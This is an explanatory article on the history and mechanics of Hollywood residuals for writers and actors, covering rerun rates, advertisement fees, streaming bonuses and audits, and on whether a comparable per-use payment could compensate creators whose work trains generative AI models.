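# Residuals as a model for paying creators whose work trains generative AI

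## What residuals are and what a payment per use requires

Residuals are additional payments that actors, writers, directors and some other workers in American film, television and radio receive when a company reuses a programme, film or advertisement they worked on. Union contracts set the amounts. For example, a musician who plays on an episode of *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* gets a session fee that covers the first broadcast and a reuse fee for every later one, according to the musicians' union AFM Local 47. The practice began in radio in the 1930s. *Disrupted Paydays* (Sanson, 2025), a study of how Hollywood pays people, finds that residuals have been central to nearly every strike by actors and writers in the industry's history, usually because a new technology had created a new way to reuse old work.

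Since 2023 some creators have asked AI companies for payments similar to Hollywood residuals. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music or video on request, depend on enormous collections of existing human work. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wants the people who made that work to be paid whenever a system earns money from it, and he calls those payments residuals. Whether the Hollywood arrangement could apply to AI depends on how residuals work and on what happens to a work when a company trains an AI system on it.

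### A kind of wage

In 1958 Robert W. Gilbert, a lawyer for entertainment unions, concluded in *"Residual Rights" Established by Collective Bargaining in Television and Radio* that a residual is, in law, "merely a special type of wage payment". Most recipients own no part of the programme and cannot legally stop a broadcast. Their claim comes from a collective agreement between the producer who employs them and the guild (the industry's word for a union) that represents them. Unlike an ordinary wage, a residual falls due when the company uses the recording again, and the worker does nothing further to earn it.

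A royalty, unlike a residual, is a payment to the owner of a copyright or similar right for permission to use the work. If the law grants no right, no royalty is owed. In the United States, for example, an over-the-air radio station can play a record without paying the performers or the record label, because their right covers only digital transmission, according to the Congressional Research Service. Screenwriters would be in much the same position without their union. Charles Slocum of the Writers Guild of America told the New York Times in 2007, in remarks reprinted by the trade outlet Below the Line, that copyright law entitles film writers only to their initial fee, because the copyright belongs to whoever finances the film.

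A levy is a charge that the law puts on a product or service, such as blank tapes, to compensate for untracked copying. It requires neither a contract with the creator nor a count of uses. Sanson also distinguishes residuals from profit shares, which a few stars negotiate for themselves and which often pay nothing. Residuals reach far more workers.

A company that buys a film from its producer did not employ the actors, and by Gilbert's account it owes them nothing unless it agrees to. The guilds met this problem early and made producers obtain an "assumption agreement" from each buyer, a promise to take over the residual payments. An AI company that copies a film from the internet has neither employed the cast nor signed such a promise, so payments to that cast would have to come from new contracts or new law.

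### From the second live show to the 1960 settlement

Early network radio was live. Kaufman, in *The Residual Effects of Residuals*, describes how the time difference meant that casts often performed a show for the East Coast and again three hours later for the West, with equal pay for both. When broadcasters realised that they could record the first performance and play the recording to the West Coast, the performers' union negotiated to keep the second fee.

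Slocum adds that network managers did not trust the recordings, so they required the cast to stay on hand in case one failed. At first, then, the second fee paid for the performers' evening, but it continued after they no longer needed to be there. By 1940 the union was trying to govern recordings generally. Broadcasting's *AFRA Offers Code to Disc Companies* (1940) reported that the American Federation of Radio Artists had sent recording companies a code that sharply restricted the use of their discs.

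The same argument arose in television on a larger scale. The Screen Actors Guild signed its first contracts for filmed television programmes in 1952, according to a timeline by SAG-AFTRA, the union into which it later merged. The contracts included payments for a small number of reruns. In August 1955 the guild struck for ten days because producers refused to pay, in the words of its executive secretary, "one cent on the second run of the film". (The second run is an episode's first rerun.) The actors evidently won this point, since the contracts that Gilbert describes three years later paid actors from the second run onward.

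Residuals for cinema films took longer to secure. Producers asked why they should pay again for labour they had already bought, while actors, as Sanson recounts, feared that old films on television would replace new productions. The Screen Actors Guild went on strike on 7 March 1960 and, according to Time, ended the strike on 18 April. Under the compromise, according to SAG-AFTRA's history of residuals, producers agreed to pay residuals on films from 1960 onwards, and the guild gave up its claim on earlier films and accepted $2.25 million to start a pension and health plan. The writers stayed out until June and won 1.2 per cent of the licence fee when a film went to television, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains*. The founding settlement for films therefore paid by use only for films from 1960 onwards, and covered the back catalogue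 with a lump sum that went to a common fund.

Kaufman notes that one can describe a residual either as pay for the value an artist contributes or as compensation for technological replacement. The history supports both readings, though the radio case looks to me too much like replacement for the value reading to explain it alone. The difference matters in practice for AI because paying for value requires someone to estimate how much value each work added, while the parties can agree on a sum for lost employment without that estimate.

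### Weights, training and outputs

A generative model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The weights determine how the model behaves. Before training they are more or less random, and a text model produces gibberish. Training adjusts them. The developer's computers take a passage from a large collection of texts, feed in the beginning, and have the model calculate a probability for every word that might come next. Suppose the passage begins "the ship left the", the next word is "harbour", and the model gave "harbour" a probability of 1 per cent. The training program works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have raised that probability, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. It repeats this for trillions of words. Developers train many image models in a similar way, adding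 random speckle to pictures and adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at removing it.

Training produces a list of weights, with no separate section for each book. One novel shifts a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other texts shift the same weights before and after it. Models can sometimes reproduce a passage from a training text almost word for word, and lawyers disagree about the legal implications, but the weights carry no label showing where the words came from.

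An output is one item that the finished model produces on request, such as a text, an image or a recording. To write a paragraph, the model does calculations on the request, picks a likely next word, adds it and repeats the process. It does not look up stored works as it writes, except in products that use retrieval, which fetch documents while answering and can log which ones they fetched. A station that reruns an episode has to broadcast that particular episode, and any viewer can note when it aired. By contrast, training takes place inside a company's data centre, where outsiders cannot see which works are used. An ordinary output also does not come with a list of the works behind it.

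### Gordon-Levitt's proposal

Gordon-Levitt first made his case during the actors' and writers' strikes of 2023, in a Washington Post article that Fox News quoted at length. He gave the example of a program that makes a whole feature film at the click of a button. Its developer would have needed countless past films as training data, so he argued that the people who made those films should receive a substantial part of whatever the program earns. He extended the principle to doctors, engineers and almost anyone else who works with a computer, and observed that the people whose jobs AI threatens also produced the data. His argument draws on both of Kaufman's readings. It also goes further than Hollywood residuals do. In an interview that TheWrap reported, he spoke of camera operators and sound mixers, but Hollywood's residuals for such crew go into pension funds.

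HitRecord, the company he founded in 2010, set out a fuller plan in *If AI businesses use your content or data*. Under the plan, AI companies could train on a person's work only if that person had opted in, and people who opted in could limit what the model may make with it. They would receive continuing payments instead of a one-off buy-out. The payments would work as follows.

1. Each time a model generates an output, the company works out how much revenue that output brought in.
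2. It sets aside a share of the revenue, which HitRecord calls the Payment Pool. The size of the share is left open, but the benchmark is YouTube, which pays roughly half of its advertising revenue to the people who make the videos.
3. The company ranks the training works by how much each contributed to the output.
4. It divides the pool accordingly, with more for the works that rank higher.

A hypothetical example shows why the ranking matters so much. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and makes 400 requests, so each output brings in 5 cents, and half of that goes into the pool. If the company divided those 2.5 cents equally among ten million works, each work would earn its author one cent after four million outputs. If the ranking credited a work with 1 per cent of the pool, its author would earn one cent after forty outputs. HitRecord rejects equal shares because they would be so small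 and because it wants the payments to reward people who distinguish themselves.

YouTube is a weaker precedent than it appears. The viewer chooses a particular video and the advertisement runs with it, so the company knows whose work the viewer watched and what it earned. An AI subscription does not show whose work an answer used or how much of the fee that answer earned. The 5 cents above came from simple division, which treats a one-line answer and a long report as equal, and any other rule would also be a choice. Kaufman sees the same gap in streaming, where subscribers pay for the whole service and no title is directly linked to revenue. HitRecord also wants people to set their own prices, but it does not explain how those prices would fit with shares decided by a ranking.

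Gordon-Levitt wrote in his 2023 article, as quoted in Kwon's *Copyright in the Age of Generative AI, Part III*, that an AI system would have to track every piece of its training data and determine which pieces influenced a given output, and how much. Someone would then have to connect each piece to one or more verified human beings and set up a way to pay them. He conceded that this would take "technology that doesn't exist yet", and he asked legislators to make the payments mandatory because he expected technology companies and studios to have no incentive to start. HitRecord also admits that current systems cannot rank inputs, but it cites unnamed technologists who think someone could build one that does. No Film School reported that at the 2026 Sundance film festival, Gordon-Levitt was still proposing ongoing compensation for creators.

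### What any payment per use needs

A scheme that pays for each use needs the same five parts whether the use is a rerun or an AI output.

1. A countable event. Even for reruns the parties had to define one. Gilbert's contracts counted by city, so that a programme was in its second run once it had aired more than once, but not more than twice, in any city. With AI the choice is wider. Kwon describes the proposal as payment whenever a work is used to train a model, whereas HitRecord would pay at each output, and those two events could be years apart.
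2. Someone who records the event. The actors' and writers' contracts of the 1950s gave this job to the producer, who had to keep or have access to records of the cities, stations and dates of every telecast.
3. A link from the work to the payee. A film has a cast list and screen credits. A picture that a program has copied from a website may have no name attached, or the wrong one.
4. A rate or a pool. A rate fixes what each use costs, as when the actors' contract set the second run at 35 per cent or more of minimum pay. With a pool, the total comes first and a rule divides it.
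5. A way for the payee to check. The same contracts opened the producer's records to reasonable inspection by the guild. That right needed defending. In 1956 the Screen Actors Guild sued over 32 episodes of the series *Cowboy G-Man*, which it said had aired at least six times, and asked the court to order an inspection of the companies' books.

People who call for AI companies to "track" the use of works tend to conflate three tasks that belong to different parts of this list: recording, verification and attribution. Suppose a café pays the farmer who supplies its onions a few pence for each bowl of soup it sells. Recording means logging each sale on the till, and verification means letting the farmer check the till roll. Attribution means working out how much of the price of a bowl is due to the onions rather than the stock, the recipe and the cook, and a better till would not help with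 that.

An AI company can easily record its outputs, and one that charges by the amount of text a customer generates already has to measure it. Verification depends largely on access, which is why HitRecord asks for rigorous third-party audits and for agencies like ASCAP, the American society that collects royalties for songwriters. Attribution is the hardest requirement to meet, and it may get harder as models grow. MIT's *When AI art has no author* describes research in which, at large enough scales, removing every image by a given artist from the training data often left a generated picture unchanged.

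Hollywood paid residuals without attribution in this sense. Nobody measured how much a supporting actor added to the audience for a rerun. The contract tied the payment to the actor's minimum pay, and writers who shared a screen credit divided their residual equally. For comedy-variety programmes, where many writers contributed jokes, the Writers Guild decided the proportions. The parties could set shares by rule because each programme had a short list of contributors, known before the first broadcast.

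## Television reruns and advertisements: payment by airing and by revenue

Some residuals in American television still depend on the number of broadcasts, as they did in the 1950s. Many others are a percentage of what a company receives for licensing a programme, so nobody has to count broadcasts. The *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025), from the Writers Guild of America East, gives the formulas for writers. Actors and directors have their own contracts.

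### Residuals that depend on the number of airings

The simplest formula covers scripted programmes made for one of the four big networks (ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC) that rerun on a network in prime time, roughly 8 to 11 in the evening. For each rerun the writer receives 100 per cent of a "residual base", a dollar amount that depends on the programme's length and the date of the writer's contract. For a half-hour episode of *The Simpsons* under a contract from June 2025, the base is $13,781, and the writer receives as much for the sixth run as for the second. The one exception is that the company can repeat up to three episodes from a new series' first season without paying, if it does so within two months of their first broadcast.

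In other slots and on other channels, the percentage falls as the number of runs increases. "Syndication" in the table means programmes made for free television outside the four networks, and "basic cable" means the channels included in an ordinary cable package.

| Run | Network, outside prime time | Syndication | Basic cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 50%, which also covers runs 3 to 5 |
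| 3 | 40% | 30% | nothing further |
| 4 and 5 | 25% each | 25% each | nothing further |
| 6 | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 7 to 10 | 15% each | 15% each | 4% each, then 3.5% each |
| 11 and 12 | 10% each | 10% each | 3%, then 2.5% |
| 13 onwards | 5% each | 5% each | 1.5% each |

For a one-hour episode of *Walker* on the CW, which counts as syndication, the base is $31,514, and the writer receives 40 per cent of it, or $12,606, for the second run. If the CW showed the episode twelve times, the writer would collect about $70,900 for the eleven reruns. A cable episode with the same base and number of reruns would earn the writer about $24,100.

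To use such a scale, the two sides must agree on which run a programme has reached. SAG-AFTRA still counts runs city by city, as the contracts of the 1950s did. An episode therefore remains in its first run even after a hundred stations in a hundred cities have each shown it once. The second run begins when any one of those stations repeats it.

The newer formulas need less counting, which sacrifices some precision but leaves the parties fewer airings to argue about. On basic cable, the company pays for runs two to five in one instalment, and it owes that money even if runs three, four and five never happen. On pay television, such as HBO, the unit is the "exhibition day", so an episode that airs eight times on the day of its premiere uses only one. The eleventh exhibition day normally triggers a fixed payment that covers a year, however often the channel shows the episode. For a one-hour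 episode of *The Penguin*, that payment is $9,577.

The writers' latest contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, freezes the run-based rates for prime-time reruns for all four years, according to the memorandum of agreement from the WGA (2026). The bases for syndication, basic cable and network reruns outside prime time rise by 1.5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in each of the next three, or about 11 per cent altogether.

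### Residuals that depend on revenue

Residuals usually stop depending on the number of airings once a programme leaves the market it was made for. When the owner of a network series licenses an episode to a subscription streaming service, a basic cable channel or a pay-television channel, the writer gets 1.2 per cent of what the owner receives, or 2 per cent for a sale to local stations. Films made for cinemas have no run-based residuals. The writer's initial fee covers cinema showings, and later licences to television or streaming pay 1.2 per cent, the same rate writers won in their 1960 strike.

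WGA East gives the example of an episode licensed to the streaming service Peacock for $1 million, payable over five years. If the company receives $50,000 of that in the last quarter of 2025, it owes the writer $600, due on 1 March 2026. The writer would get the same amount however many times Peacock streamed the episode that quarter. At 1.2 per cent, a company would have to receive about $1.15 million for a half-hour episode for the residual to match that of one prime-time rerun.

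Several formulas mix the two methods. When a network episode goes to a free streaming service with advertisements, the writer gets 5.5 per cent of the minimum fee for each of the first two 26-week periods and 2 per cent of receipts after that. Programmes made for the big subscription services earn a fixed sum for each year they stay available, with a bonus for the most watched.

Rules determine how a programme's writers share its residuals. If one writer has the story credit on a television drama and another has the teleplay credit, the first receives 25 per cent of the revenue-based payment and the second 75 per cent. On a comedy-variety show whose writers work as a pool for a guaranteed term, each writer's share is proportional to salary rather than based on a judgement about whose jokes mattered most. A writer who earned $15,000 of a $40,000 total receives 37.5 per cent.

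A percentage of revenue would suit AI better than a fee per airing, because an AI company knows its income even if nobody can say which works it used on a given day. The scheme would still need a rule for dividing the money between works, because an AI subscription, unlike most television licences, does not specify particular works.

### From a broadcast to a cheque

In one of WGA East's examples, NBC reruns a half-hour episode of *St. Denis Medical* in prime time on 13 August 2025. The company owes the episode's writer $13,781 and the series' creator another $2,572, and it has 30 days to pay. For a rerun on basic cable or in syndication, it would have about four months.

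The company must first record that the rerun aired. Backstage's *Want to Make Sure You’re Getting the Right Residuals?* describes studios tracking their own licences and airings in in-house systems, where staff enter data by hand from spreadsheets. The studio or its payroll firm then sends a cheque to the guild, which receives between 100 and more than 5,000 cheques a day. Guild staff check the name, credit, market and amount against the contract before posting the cheque to the writer. If the company pays late, it owes interest of 1.5 per cent a month, or about $207 a month on $13,781.

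Actors' cheques take a similar route in far greater numbers. SAG-AFTRA processed more than 6 million payments in 2025, according to its *Plotting the Trajectory of a Residuals Check* (2026). Studios and payroll firms send the union boxes of cheques. The cheques show the payee and amount but not what the payment is for, so union staff match them to separate payment reports, correct errors and ask the payer for anything missing. The actor's statement can still be hard to read. SAG-AFTRA warns members that some producers combine payments for several markets into one line, so the other markets show $0.00 even though the actor has received the money. A company that overpays an actor because of a wrong air date may take the money back.

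If a company misses a rerun, it sends no residual payment, and someone else has to notice. The Writers Guild does some of this checking by subscribing to outside monitoring services, which cover nearly everything on television by market, city, station, date and time. It uses their records to research possible claims. Actors are expected to do more of the checking themselves. SAG-AFTRA's *Back to the Basics* advises them to keep pay stubs and contracts, follow where their work is released, and contact the union if they haven't been paid within six months of its release on a new platform. It also advises them, when possible, to watch the production and note the scenes in which they can be seen or heard, presumably so that they can show they are in the version that aired. The union's 14-person claims department then handles the claim. SAG-AFTRA says the department's staff have to know essentially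 every television agreement since the 1950s, because old terms still govern payments for old programmes.

Evidence of an airing does not guarantee prompt payment, however. *An Actor's Cautionary Tale* (Handel, 2014) describes a voice actor who filed a claim in February 2011 over a Warner Bros. cartoon. Boomerang, a channel with the same parent company as Warner Bros., had failed to report thousands of reruns over several years. The union had data that contradicted the studio's, but the studio's residuals department resisted it, and the dispute lasted three and a half years. Handel, an entertainment lawyer who has written a book on residuals, was surprised to find that the union contracts did not oblige the studio to supply any particular data.

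### Does anyone track airings?

The common claim that very few platforms track when programmes air goes back to 2022 coverage of WIOpro, a subscription service that lets people look up broadcasts of their own work. Handel, one of its owners, told Backstage that actors miss payments because the industry does little to actively monitor airings. Backstage added that the unions lacked the capacity to track what each member was due.

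This is hard to reconcile with the Writers Guild's monitoring subscriptions, or with the actors' union having its own count of the Boomerang reruns a decade earlier. Commercial schedule data also existed long before WIOpro went on sale. In a press release, WIOpro's parent company, WIO (2024), described a ten-year relationship with Gracenote, the part of the ratings company Nielsen that sells programme listings and related data. Studios also know which titles they have licensed and to whom, because they negotiated the licences.

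Individual actors and composers lacked a cheap way to search such data themselves. At its launch, WIOpro covered about 500,000 programmes on more than 45,000 networks in 55 countries, according to Playback's *Canadian composer launches software to track TV airings*. Prices started at $9 a year to follow a single film or episode, and FutureParty's *WIOpro unleashes residuals and royalties watchdog* put the top individual plan at $1,299 for up to 10,000 titles. WIOpro had no streaming data at first. A user who found airings without matching payments could take the list to the union, which would then ask the studio about them.

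The owners reported finding missing payments. Handel said that the first time he used the software, he found that his client was not being paid for a series of 180 episodes, and his co-founder, the composer Shawn Pierce, traced $50,000 in missing royalties. These cases show that a payee with independent data can catch omissions, but not how common omissions are. Pierce did not accuse the studios of cheating, and he thought the unions did a good job of collecting. He attributed much of the problem to inconsistent reports from broadcasters outside North America. Handel blamed hand-coded systems and spreadsheets. In both accounts, the airings are recorded somewhere, and the errors occur when people copy them into the payment system.

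By May 2024, WIO had turned towards music. It announced a new agreement with Gracenote and LookBack, a feature that searches past schedules, both aimed mainly at the societies that collect royalties for composers.

### How much goes unpaid

Handel also gave the best-known estimate of unpaid residuals. He told Backstage that the industry pays about $3 billion a year in entertainment residuals and more than $750 million for advertisements. He said that 10 to 15 per cent of residuals, "or half a billion dollars", go unpaid.

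The figures are consistent only on some readings. Ten to 15 per cent of $3 billion is $300 million to $450 million, which is less than half a billion. With advertisements included, it is $375 million to about $563 million. But $3 billion is the amount paid, and Handel may have meant a share of the amount owed, which would be larger. The missing sum would then be $333 million to $529 million without advertisements, or $417 million to $662 million with them. Half a billion falls within all of these ranges except the first.

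There is much less evidence for the percentage itself. Handel based it on research with industry insiders, and the Backstage article does not explain how he derived a number from their answers. He also co-owned a product that would sell better if people believed that a lot of money was missing. He knows the field well, having served as outside counsel to SAG-AFTRA, and the estimate may be about right. But nobody seems to have published an audit or a sample of airings that would test it.

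Unpaid residuals, which the company never sent, are often confused with unclaimed ones. SAG-AFTRA's *Unclaimed Residuals* explains that the union holds unclaimed residuals because it cannot locate the performer or the heirs. When WIOpro launched, SAG-AFTRA's unclaimed fund stood at $76 million, 40 per cent more than six years before. Better tracking of broadcasts would not reduce that sum, since the missing information is the payee's address. A payment scheme for AI training would probably face the same problem on a larger scale.

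### Advertisements

An actor in a television advertisement gets a session fee for the day's work, currently $855.20 for a main performer on camera, and further payments for use. Under the rates SAG-AFTRA (2026) updated in April, a producer may use an advertisement for 24 months before it has to negotiate again. Within that time it buys use by category, such as national network, cable or streaming, and usually by cycles of four weeks, 13 weeks or a year. It can combine different categories and cycle lengths. Performers also receive a holding fee every 13 weeks in return for not advertising a competitor. The payroll company pays performers directly, not through the union's residuals office.

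Class A is the purest case of payment by airing. It covers advertisements that appear nationwide in the same slot of the same programme, and the advertiser pays for each use. However, advertisers and agencies that have signed the contract can cap payments to an on-camera performer at $20,000 per 13 weeks. Once payments reach the cap, further airings in that period cost nothing.

For small broadcast channels such as ION and "diginets", the secondary channels that local stations transmit alongside their main one, the producer of a commercial can pay $32.03 per use or $5,460 up front for unlimited use over 13 weeks. The flat fee becomes cheaper at the 171st airing, so it suits advertisers who expect to air a commercial about twice a day or more.

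Most other categories have only flat fees. Four weeks on streaming platforms cost $1,300 and a year costs $10,000, however many people see the advertisement. Four weeks on local cable systems cost $300, $600 or $900, depending on whether the systems have up to one, two or three million subscribers. A manufacturer that makes an advertisement for its dealers to broadcast owes the fee when it ships the advertisement, even if no dealer uses it.

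Shipping an advertisement to dealers is probably the closest thing in these contracts to handing a work over for training. The performer gets paid because the work has become available for use, and nobody tracks what happens to it afterwards. An AI company could also adapt the fees by cycle, paying for each year that it sells a model trained on a given work. The parties would only have to know that the model was still on sale and that the work was in the training data, which the company would still have to disclose.

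### Identifying the advertisement

Paying by use requires knowing which advertisement ran. A campaign may have many versions with different performers, and for a long time advertisers, agencies and broadcasters labelled them differently. In 2013 the union and the advertising industry agreed on a single coding system, Ad-ID, for every advertisement with union performers on television, radio or digital platforms, as SHOOTonline's *SAG-AFTRA's National Board Approves Commercials Deal* reported. Producers had until the end of March 2014 to adopt it. They also had to file their payroll reports electronically by that date, according to a press report reposted by Palace Music Group (2013).

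AD-ID, which issues the codes, warns in its *SAG-AFTRA FAQ* that a producer who registers a prefix and then invents the rest of the code breaks the rule just as if they had used no code. AD-ID argues that a mixture of identifiers and manual calculation puts accurate payment at risk. It has an interest in saying so, but the union and the advertisers accepted the point when they made the code compulsory.

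Late payment now costs producers more as well. The Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025), guidance from the body that bargains for the advertisers, confirms that after 25 business days a producer owes $13.09 for each further day, even if neither the performer nor the union has complained. This helps performers when a producer knowingly delays payment, but it is less useful to those who never find out that the advertisement aired. Here too, no published study seems to have measured how often that happens.

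### The trial of payment by audience

Advertisers had wanted to base performers' pay on gross rating points, the measure of audience they already used to buy airtime, instead of on the number of airings. One point represents 1 per cent of the target population, so an advertisement that reaches 5 per cent of that population in each of three airings earns 15 points. The advertisers' lead negotiator, Douglas J. Wood, complained in NextTV's *Advertisers Seek Rewrite on Talent Contracts* that the payment rules dated from the early 1950s, and that performers' fees for a broadcast with a tiny audience could exceed the price of the airtime.

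According to *Actors ratify commercials contracts* (Verrier, 2009), the unions rejected this demand in the 2009 negotiations but agreed to study it. The agreement provided for a two-year pilot study of a model from the consultants Booz & Co. SAG-AFTRA's *Joint SAG and AFTRA National Board Directors Approves Commercials Contract Agreements* (2009) adds that the unions and the industry were to hire a consultant together and pay for the study from two joint funds.

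In July 2012 the two sides postponed early talks on a new contract because they needed more time for the trial's "data challenges", according to Reel Chicago's *SAG-AFTRA postpones early commercial contract talks*. The union's board approved a follow-up, the Clearinghouse Project, to deal with some of them, according to a union statement that Daily3MovieNews (2012) reposted. In a slide presentation in March 2013, the ANA (2013), the advertisers' national association, maintained that the audience model "works" but listed the lack of a common indicator among the difficulties. The contract agreed a few weeks later made Ad-ID compulsory and left the audience model for further study. The 2026 rates include no fee based on ratings.

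The unions had their own reasons to resist, since performers in advertisements with small audiences stood to lose money. The two sides also struggled to connect audience and purchase records to particular advertisements, even though ratings companies already measured audiences, advertisers knew what they had bought, and each advertisement had a short, known cast. HitRecord's ranking plan for AI needs far more such connections.

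### Netflix and *Bird Box*

Revenue-based residuals don't require counting airings, but they depend on a licence fee that reflects the film's market value. If a studio licenses a film to an unrelated broadcaster, the fee is on record and both companies had reason to bargain over it. If a streaming company makes a film for its own service, there may be no licence fee, in which case a residual of 1.2 per cent of the fee would be zero. The writers' contract therefore has the company "impute" a fee, that is, estimate one from what unrelated parties pay for comparable films.

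The Writers Guild and Netflix disagreed about that figure for the thriller *Bird Box*, and in 2022 an arbitrator ruled for the guild. Netflix had to pay the film's writer $850,000 in residuals and $350,000 in interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arbitrator rules in favor of WGA, Netflix pays millions more in residuals*. At 1.2 per cent, a residual of $850,000 corresponds to a licence fee of about $71 million. The guild said the ruling affected 139 other Netflix films and brought an additional $42 million to 216 writers. It was also pursuing about $13.5 million in interest on those films.

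The dispute was over what a hypothetical buyer would have paid, not over viewing figures. Netflix had published those itself, 282 million hours in the first 28 days, and the formula did not use them. The directors' and actors' unions had already accepted a different formula from Netflix, and the Writers Guild estimated that its members received $20 million more through arbitration than they would have under that formula. The two methods, each accepted or defended by a Hollywood union, thus produced values for the same films that differed by almost a factor of two.

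WGA West had already recovered money on similar claims before the *Bird Box* award. *Contract Enforcement Paid Writers Millions in 2021* (2022) reports that the guild's lawyers collected more than $18 million for members that year in pay, residuals, benefit contributions and interest. Almost $10 million came from claims that companies had undervalued licences to streaming platforms they also owned. Interest on payments that were merely late came to $156,245.

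The contract also lets companies set other figures. For a cheaper streaming series, the writer's initial fee covers the first 26 weeks, and the 1.2 per cent applies only to the part of the licence fee assigned to the period after that. The company decides how to divide the licence fee between the two periods. In WGA East's example, a studio receives $1 million for five years and assigns half to the first 26 weeks, which leaves the writer $6,000. If it assigned 70 per cent, the writer would get $3,600.

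AI companies would have to put a price on their own use even more often than Netflix does. A company that builds a model into its search engine or office software may charge nothing extra for it, so its accountants would decide how much revenue to attribute to the model. Payees would need the right to challenge that figure and an outside benchmark to compare it with. Film writers can use the prices of comparable films. The nearest equivalent for training data would be licences between unrelated companies, but the terms of those licences are often confidential.

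### Reporting and audits in 2026

The writers' 2026 contract gives them more detailed information about revenue. According to the WGA's summary, the major studios must report foreign and domestic receipts separately, and must also report separate figures for subscription streaming, download rentals and pay television. Each studio agrees the details, including the starting dates, in its own side letter with the guild. Actors had already won separate reporting of foreign receipts in their 2023 contract, starting on dates between January 2024 and January 2027, according to *Read Full SAG-AFTRA Deal Summary Released Ahead of Ratification Vote*.

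The separate figures matter because the formulas differ by source of revenue. Writers of a half-hour comedy-variety programme, for example, receive 1.2 per cent of foreign receipts only after those receipts reach $182,500. A guild that sees only a worldwide total cannot tell whether foreign receipts have reached that threshold.

The companies still produce the reports, and the writers', actors' and directors' unions check them through a joint audit programme that the producers help to fund. The 2023 actors' contract raised the programme's funding by 15 per cent. The 2026 writers' agreement renews that funding at its current level until 2030, provided all three unions keep paying their share. Pierce, the composer behind WIOpro, pointed out that audits can be expensive and slow, which is a reason for unions to share the cost. Most people whose work AI companies have used for training have no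 union to share the cost of an audit with.

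## Streaming: every view is recorded, but few creators see the record

Streaming removes much of the record-keeping trouble of broadcast television. A station sends out one signal, and someone else has to estimate how many people watched. A streaming service sends the programme separately to each subscriber who plays it, so its computers can log the title and how long it played, and nobody has to enter air dates by hand.

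Verification has become harder, though. Anyone could follow the ratings of a broadcast hit. Marketplace's *Streaming data transparency a vast and contested terrain for Hollywood creatives* (2023) cites the sitcom *Cheers*, which had 26 million viewers a week by the end of its run in 1993. Streaming services keep most of their figures private, although the basic residual for a programme made for streaming doesn't depend on them.

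### A fixed sum that depends on the size of the service

The main rules for writers cover scripted series and films that a company makes for a subscription service on a budget above a set level. The writer's initial fee pays for the first 90 days of worldwide streaming. After that, the company owes a residual for each year the programme stays on the service.

Under the 2026 WGA contract, the company calculates the residual for use in the United States and Canada by multiplying a base for the programme's length by a percentage for the year of use and a factor for the number of subscribers. The base is $30,398 for a one-hour episode written before May 2027. Most of the big services also pay a foreign residual, whose factor ranges from 47 per cent for a service with fewer than 20 million foreign subscribers to 95 per cent for one with at least 75 million. The top foreign factor was 90 per cent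 until this year.

The table gives the resulting residuals for one episode over three years, taken from the WGA's summary of the contract. The dates refer to when the episode is written.

| Service | One hour, 2026–27 | One hour, 2029–30 | Half hour, 2026–27 | Half hour, 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, Amazon, Disney+ with Hulu | $89,370 | $93,895 | $49,169 | $51,659 |
| Paramount+ | $76,603 | $80,481 | $42,144 | $44,279 |
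| Apple TV+ | $53,622 | $56,337 | $29,501 | $30,995 |
| HBO Max, Peacock | $36,478 | $38,324 | $20,069 | $21,085 |

The last row covers domestic use only. Peacock has no foreign service, and HBO Max pays 1.2 per cent of its foreign licence fees instead of a fixed sum.

A one-hour episode written for Netflix this year will therefore earn its writers $89,370 over three years, whether one million households watch it or fifty million. About $33,500 of that is for the first year. The same script would earn $36,478 on Peacock, even if more households watched it there.

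Even the number of subscribers can be hard to agree on. The 2023 contract, which the Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023) reproduces in full, counts subscribers on 1 July each year and excludes people on free trials. But many people get Amazon's video service as part of Prime, which they may have joined for the free shipping. If the guild and the company can't agree on how to classify such a bundle, each gives an arbitrator its best offer, and the arbitrator must choose one. Selling AI as part of an office software package would raise the same question.

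### The success bonus

The 2023 strikes added a payment that does depend on viewing. A series or film earns it if its "views" in the first 90 days reach 20 per cent of the service's subscribers in the United States and Canada. The service calculates views by dividing the total hours subscribers watched by the running time of the whole season or film.

Suppose a service has 80 million domestic subscribers and releases an eight-hour season. The threshold is 20 per cent of 80 million, or 16 million views, which takes 128 million hours of viewing. Sixteen million subscribers could reach it by watching the whole season, or 32 million by watching half, so a view does not correspond to a particular person. Each episode of a weekly series has its own 90 days. A title that misses the threshold can still qualify in the first 90 days of any later year of residuals.

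The writers' bonus was originally 50 per cent of that year's fixed residual, domestic and foreign combined. According to the WGA (2023), the bonus on the largest services was $16,415 for a one-hour episode, $9,031 for a half-hour episode and $40,500 for a film that cost more than $30 million to make. The 2026 contract raises the rate to 75 per cent for titles released from 1 January 2027. According to the WGA, the new bonus on the largest services is $25,135 for a one-hour episode written in the contract's first year and $13,829 for a half-hour one.

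Even with the bonus, pay follows viewing only loosely. Suppose the eight-hour season above consists of eight one-hour episodes, written this year and released in 2027. Its writers get no bonus if viewers watch 127 million hours, but share $201,080 at either 128 million or 500 million. Most of a successful writer's residuals still come from the fixed part, since one bonus adds about 28 per cent to what a one-hour episode earns over three years.

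For a half-hour episode, the original bonus of $9,031 was about two-thirds of what a writer gets for a single prime-time rerun on network television. One showrunner whose series qualified told Low, in *The First Shows Where Writers Scored Streaming Bonuses*, that the bonus was "Better than nothing, but nowhere near traditional TV residuals".

Actors have the same threshold but divide the money differently. Under their 2023 contract, as Low describes it, the cast of a qualifying title receives a bonus of 75 per cent of the residual, and the studio pays another 25 per cent into a fund for the casts of other streaming programmes. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) says members approved the 2026 contract on 4 June. The new contract raises the payment into the fund to 35 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios,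 Including Merged Pension Plan*. If the actors' residuals on a hit came to $1 million, the studio would now pay $350,000 into the fund instead of $250,000.

The fund is a pool in the sense used earlier. Whether a studio has to pay into it depends on viewing figures, but the money goes to actors whose own programmes may have had small audiences.

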